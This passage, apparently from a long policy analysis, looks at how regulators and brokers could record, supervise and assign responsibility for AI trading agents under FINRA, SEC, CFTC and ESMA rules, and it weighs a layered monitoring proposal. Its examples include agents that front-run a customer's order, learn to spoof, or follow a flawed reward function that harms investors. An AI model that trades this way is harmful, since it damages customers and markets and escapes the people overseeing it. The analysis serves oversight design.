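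| Rejections and the check that failed | Separating a well-behaved agent from a well-guarded one | EU systems must allow analysis of rejected orders; not listed among the CAT's events |
| Fills, changes and cancellations | Running order-pattern tests | Required in the EU, and in the US through the CAT |
| Alerts and the analyst's decision | Finding repeated patterns and checking the monitor | EU firms must keep the analysis for five years |

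Current rules cover what happened in the market most thoroughly and the first three rows of the table least. That made sense when a trader's thoughts left no record, but an auditor who wants to rerun a language model's decision needs both the saved text and the same model version. If the developer withdraws that version, someone has to keep it available for the auditor to use.

When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker has the orders, rejections and fills, while the company that runs the agent has the instructions and other text the agent read. The CAT already handles a similar split by linking identifiers from one firm to the next, and one more link would extend the chain back to the agent's decision. The agent could attach an identifier to each order and a hash of the text it had read. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The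 broker would store the hash without seeing the text, and an auditor could later check that the text the agent's company handed over matched the hash. This wouldn't prove that the company had given the model that text, but it would prevent the company from rewriting the record after an investigation began.

The two companies' clocks also have to agree. In the front-running example, the customer's order entered the agent's context at 10:00:02, and the agent bought shares for the house at 10:00:05. If the clock that timed the context ran four seconds fast, the log would show the order arriving at 10:00:06, after the purchase, and the agent would wrongly appear not to have front-run it. The SEC's proposed limit of 50 milliseconds would be more than strict enough to prevent this error, but it would apply to financial firms' clocks and presumably not to an AI company's.

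Saving this text in a central database would be a mistake. The text could include a customer's holdings, plans and private conversations, and regulators recently removed much less sensitive details from the CAT because of concerns about privacy and hacking. It would be safer for each company to keep its own part and give regulators the text for particular orders on request. The central database would then need to hold only the identifier and the hash.

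## Who must supervise the agent and answer for it

A person or company must test a trading agent against its specification, watch it trade and answer for the result. Even an exact specification for placing and cancelling orders doesn't remove this need, because nobody can fine an agent or take away its license. For a human trader at a brokerage, the employer clearly has this responsibility. It is less clear who has it for an agent, because one company may have trained the model, another may carry the account, and a customer who knows little about either may have connected the two.

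### The candidates

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | Duties that don't depend on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who connects an agent | The instructions and the account's activity | The goal, the money at risk and whether the agent stays connected | Few in the US; EU rules on misleading signals |
| Broker that carries the account | Orders, rejections and fills | Whether an order goes through | Pre-trade controls and supervision of its own business |
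| Firm that runs its own agent | Almost everything except how the developer trained the model | Prompts, tools, limits and the model it uses | FINRA's supervision rule for US brokers; RTS 6 for EU investment firms |
| Model's developer | Prompts and reasoning on its own servers | Training and model versions | None specific to trading, unless the law treats it as an adviser or broker |

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a firm runs its own agent, because the same company chooses the goal, controls the orders and keeps the profit. The customer also controls the goal, but would struggle to notice spoofing among hundreds of tool calls a day. The developer could do the most to change how the model behaves everywhere, but doesn't know which account an order belongs to or what else is in the order book.

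It's unsettled whether US securities law binds the developer. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, raises the possibility that a fully autonomous system gives investment advice in the legal sense. Someone would then have to register as the adviser and owe the customer a fiduciary duty. That could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers think the SEC may settle this case by case, with years of litigation, as happened with crypto.

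### Supervision duties in the US

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each broker to supervise the activities of its "associated persons", mainly its staff, through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. An AI agent isn't an associated person, but the employees who choose its model, write its prompt and switch it on are. A broker that runs an agent therefore has to supervise it through them.

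Regulatory Notice 15-09, which FINRA issued in 2015 for firms that trade by algorithm, suggests that this supervision cover risk assessment, software development, testing, the live trading systems, and communication between compliance staff and the people who write the strategies. Most of this applies to a language model if the firm treats the prompt, the tool descriptions and the model version as code. If a firm reviews every change to its order-routing software but lets a trader rewrite the agent's prompt without review, it misses the part that most affects what the agent does.

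FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminds firms that existing rules apply when they use language models, including models from a vendor. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) takes the same view of agentic AI, because the SEC and FINRA treat firms' obligations as technology-neutral. FINRA also expects a firm that uses a model to help with supervision to consider how accurate and reliable the model is. That expectation would apply to surveillance monitors like those tested in *ReguSim*.

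### What a supervision claim can do without intent

The CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise diligently how their staff and agents handle accounts. A firm can breach that duty even if nobody there intended to manipulate the market. Gregory Scopino argued in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015) that duties of this kind can fill much of the gap left by rules that require proof of intent.

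Suppose a registered firm's agent learns to spoof and sets off 12 large-order alerts in two months, and nobody opens them. To prove spoofing, the CFTC would need evidence that someone intended to cancel the orders before they filled. A failure-to-supervise case would require ordinary documentary evidence: the alerts, a log showing that they went unread, and documents showing that a diligent firm would have read them.

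The duty to supervise also encourages testing, because failing to test can itself be a breach, whereas a rule based on intent discourages testing. A written specification would help a court judge whether supervision was "diligent", just as it would help a court judge whether "reasonable steps" were taken.

The duty to supervise doesn't impose strict liability, so a firm that supervised its agent well and still missed the spoofing may owe nothing under this rule, even though other traders lost money. A failure-to-supervise finding also describes the misconduct less accurately than a manipulation finding and may carry a lighter penalty.

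The more serious limit is that the duty applies only to supervised firms. If a customer connects an agent that runs on an AI company's servers, the customer isn't registered with anyone, and the AI company probably isn't either. The broker is registered, but it can argue that the agent isn't its employee, its software or its business. Scopino's argument works best for a firm that runs its own agent, but in that case the responsible party was already fairly easy to identify.

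### RTS 6 and the firm that uses someone else's model

EU law is more explicit about third-party algorithms. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA states that an investment firm using one remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with RTS 6. The firm must understand and control the algorithm well enough to demonstrate compliance. Its contract with the provider should give the firm access to data and test documents, and let it suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent.

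A firm can meet the last condition with a language model by cutting off the agent's access to the order system. Getting enough information is harder, because few brokers could persuade a large AI company to explain how it trained a model. Yet RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable, but the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be. A firm can probably do better by showing how the agent responds to controlled changes than by asking the model to explain itself. For example, it could test whether the agent still offers 40 lots when its orders are hidden.

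Firms must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter the algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing an outside provider and trading a new type of instrument. Under this definition, a new model version is almost certainly a material change, and a new sentence in the prompt may be one. The firm must timestamp, approve and record each change, so it needs a contract that stops the developer from replacing the model without notice.

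ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tests. An agent that keeps notes is especially prone to this. Suppose a firm retests its agent whenever the share of orders it cancels rises by at least 5 percentage points in a month. If the share starts at 20% and rises by 3 points a month, it reaches 38% after six months without triggering a test. If the firm instead compared each month's share with that of the last tested version, it would retest in the second month, when the share reached 26%.

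Counting strategies is a related problem. ESMA wants each trading strategy to be testable and distinguishable, so that a supervisor can trace bad conduct to the strategy that caused it. It objects to firms that lump everything into one strategy and to firms that claim to have thousands. A broker that hosts agents for 100,000 customers, each with different instructions, could plausibly do either. The broker should probably test each combination of model, standing prompt and tools as a unit, using a varied sample of customer instructions that includes some reckless ones. To trace misconduct, it still needs to know which customer's instructions produced each order.

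The firm must also assess its own compliance once a year. ESMA expects it to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6. The risk management function leads the assessment, internal audit reviews it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. National regulators should check how the firm has taken its use of AI into account. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* advises firms to address AI specifically in the assessment. It also describes ESMA's expectation that both the trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor trading in real time. An agent that trades around the clock therefore needs independent risk staff on duty at all hours.

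A required stress test is less informative about conduct because it checks capacity. The firm must show that its systems could handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, and an agent that spoofs on every order can pass. The test may be too lenient even on capacity for retail agents, which could more than double their trading in a few months if they grew as fast as Robinhood's.

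### Orders from outside the firm

RTS 6 also covers firms that give clients direct electronic access, which lets clients send orders to a trading venue under the firm's trading code. The firm must ensure that these clients comply, and if a client isn't an investment firm, the firm alone is responsible. A specification for customers' agents would need something close to this. But an ordinary retail app, where the broker handles the order before it reaches the venue, probably doesn't count as direct electronic access.

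Another passage in the briefing might cover the retail case anyway. When one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. Read literally, this could make a retail broker responsible for testing every agent its customers connect. CMS finds it unclear how the rule would work in practice and whether ESMA meant it to cover only outsourced trading. ESMA's example involves two firms, which suggests the narrower reading.

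If the broader reading prevailed, a broker couldn't inspect thousands of unfamiliar agents, but it could require each one to pass a test before connecting. The agent would trade for an hour in a simulator with the broker's conduct checks switched off, and the broker would refuse access if it spoofed or repeatedly traded with itself. Judging by the model fees in Nandi and colleagues' study, the cost wouldn't be prohibitive. But a customer could change the prompt, or the developer could change the model, an hour after the agent passed. The broker would therefore have to repeat the test at random times and use live surveillance to catch agents that behaved differently in the real market.

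### FINRA's two reports on agents

FINRA tells brokers its concerns in an annual oversight report. The 2026 edition added a section on generative AI, *GenAI*, which listed the risks of agents and questions for firms to consider. One of those risks is that a poorly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors or markets, as happened in Byrd's simulations. By the time the 2027 edition came out on December 7, 2026, 25% of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

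| Subject | 2026 report | 2027 report |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Consider how to monitor it | Keep it narrow, with no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems |
| Records | Consider how to track the agent's actions and decisions | Keep detailed activity logs |
| Human control | Consider where to put a person in the loop | Give someone clear authority to shut the agent down |

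The later advice is much more concrete, and part of it seems to conflict with what brokers are selling, because an agent without access to trading systems can't trade. In January 2026, Ruppert had mentioned trade execution agents without suggesting that firms avoid them.

Whether there is a conflict depends on whose agents FINRA has in mind. The report advises brokers on the tools they use, so the suggestion most naturally applies to an agent in a firm's own operations, such as one that summarizes customers' emails and doesn't need access to the order system. The suggestion would then not cover a customer's outside agent, because the broker doesn't use it. An agent built into the broker's own app is harder to exclude, since the broker supplies it and deliberately connects it to the trading system. Whatever FINRA meant, its suggested practices are not a ban. FINRA would help brokers by saying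 which safeguards should replace denying access when the agent's whole job is trading.

A supervisor who can shut down an agent also needs a way to cancel its open orders and a rule for deciding whether to keep or close its positions. If the supervisor disconnects an agent that has six open orders and a half-finished purchase, the orders stay in the book at prices that nobody is updating.

### The dispute over customers' agents

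Other brokers, like Robinhood, let customers connect agents. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* names IG Group and eToro among them, and reports that MetaQuotes and Spotware, which own most of the industry's third-party trading infrastructure, have their own versions. If nobody supervises these agents by default, that will soon be true at many brokers.

There is a reasonable argument for Robinhood's position that it doesn't supervise or audit connected agents and that customers bear the risk. Brokers that only carry out orders have never had to supervise how their customers make decisions. A customer may follow a newsletter, a relative or a home-made program, and the broker checks the orders but not the reasoning behind them. An outside agent can look like another source of trading ideas.

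The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a newsletter can't place an order. Robinhood also built a server for these agents and marketed it to customers who may never have traded by algorithm before. A contract can divide losses between the broker and its customer, but it can't determine whom a regulator may sanction. According to LexBlog, the disclosures suggest that the user answers even for the agent's criminal violations, but they don't settle the regulatory questions. The broker's pre-trade controls and its duty not to facilitate layering apply whether a person or an agent decided on the orders.

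On June 23, 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. The published letter carries seven names, but *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), a release from Foster's office, lists an eighth signer, Brittany Pettersen. They asked whether the SEC had approved the launch in any form and whether it had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They also asked what liability developers bear and when an agent or its developer must register. The question most relevant to a specification is what analysis the SEC has done of whether particular models can comply with securities law, including the rules on manipulation. This question is partly empirical, and the SEC could begin to answer it with a simulator and a small budget.

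The members wanted answers to their letter by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), found no public reply by August 13 and pointed out that a letter from minority-party members doesn't compel anyone to respond. The SEC's examination priorities for 2027, published in October, include advisers' conflicts of interest, AI-powered cyberattacks and brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). That regulation requires brokers to put retail customers first when making recommendations. Robinhood states that it doesn't recommend the connected agents, which would help keep those agents outside the regulation. That argument is harder to make for an agent inside the broker's own app that picks the stocks itself.

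The closest thing to an official position is a speech that SEC chairman Paul Atkins gave in May 2026, before the letter. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC wouldn't dictate which models they use. This makes responsibility fairly clear when a broker hosts its own agents. According to elmerdata.ai, it doesn't settle the case the lawmakers asked about, in which the broker provides the account, a developer provides the model and the customer connects them, because it's unclear who deployed the tool.

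A workable arrangement would hold each party responsible for what it can control. The broker would answer for the orders it lets through, including any pattern its surveillance should have caught. The customer would answer for its instructions and for ignoring warnings. The developer would have to keep model versions and reasoning available to investigators and, if it markets the model for trading, publish results on a standard conduct test. Only the broker's part has much basis in current US law, and it is also the most useful to enforce first because the broker is already licensed and can stop an order.

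### Oversight in four layers

Kurshan and colleagues propose a more ambitious system in *The Agentic Regulator*. They would divide oversight among software modules, some of them AI agents themselves, in four layers. Suppose one trading agent places false bids through one broker while another sells shares through a second broker. Each layer would see a different part of the scheme:

| Layer | Who runs it | What it would see |
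|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation beside each model | The firm | One agent's orders, within milliseconds |
| Governance across the firm | The firm | Either the bids or the sales |
| External regulation | Regulators | Anonymized data from both brokers |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Whether the other layers work |

The third layer is the strongest part of the proposal, since no single firm could detect this scheme. But to match the two halves in anonymous data, the regulator needs a lasting code for each account or its owner, which makes the data less anonymous. The first layer would be limited mostly to simple checks like the ones brokers already run, because a language model can't review an order in milliseconds.

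Kurshan and colleagues also want an agent's autonomy to change with the risk, so that an agent that normally trades alone must get a person's approval when conditions become dangerous. This suits a trading desk with staff on duty. At a retail broker, a sudden market fall would send approval requests to a hundred thousand customers at once, many of them asleep or at work, and an agent might be unable to sell when its customer most wanted it to.

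Adding layers also increases false alerts. Suppose three layers each catch 80% of manipulative sessions and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, and their errors are independent. The table uses the earlier example of 100 manipulative and 99,900 honest sessions.

| Rule for stopping an agent | Manipulative sessions stopped | Honest sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One layer acting alone | 80 | 999 |
| Any of the three layers raises an alert | About 99 | About 2,970 |
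| At least two layers raise an alert | About 90 | About 30 |

Requiring two layers to agree looks far better than either alternative. But the figures depend on the layers making independent errors, and three monitors built on the same language model probably would not. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied components for robustness and note that financial firms rely heavily on a few vendors' models. To vary their components, firms would have to buy, test and maintain several different systems, which a large bank can afford much more easily than a small broker.

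The proposal would also need legal rules about the layers. If a regulator's module monitored an agent for a year without raising a concern, and someone later discovered that the agent had been spoofing, the firm would cite the lack of warnings in its defense. The first two layers also depend on a firm to host them. If a customer connects an agent from outside, the module beside the model would have to run at an AI company that no financial regulator supervises, so the architecture can't work for that agent until the law establishes who must comply.
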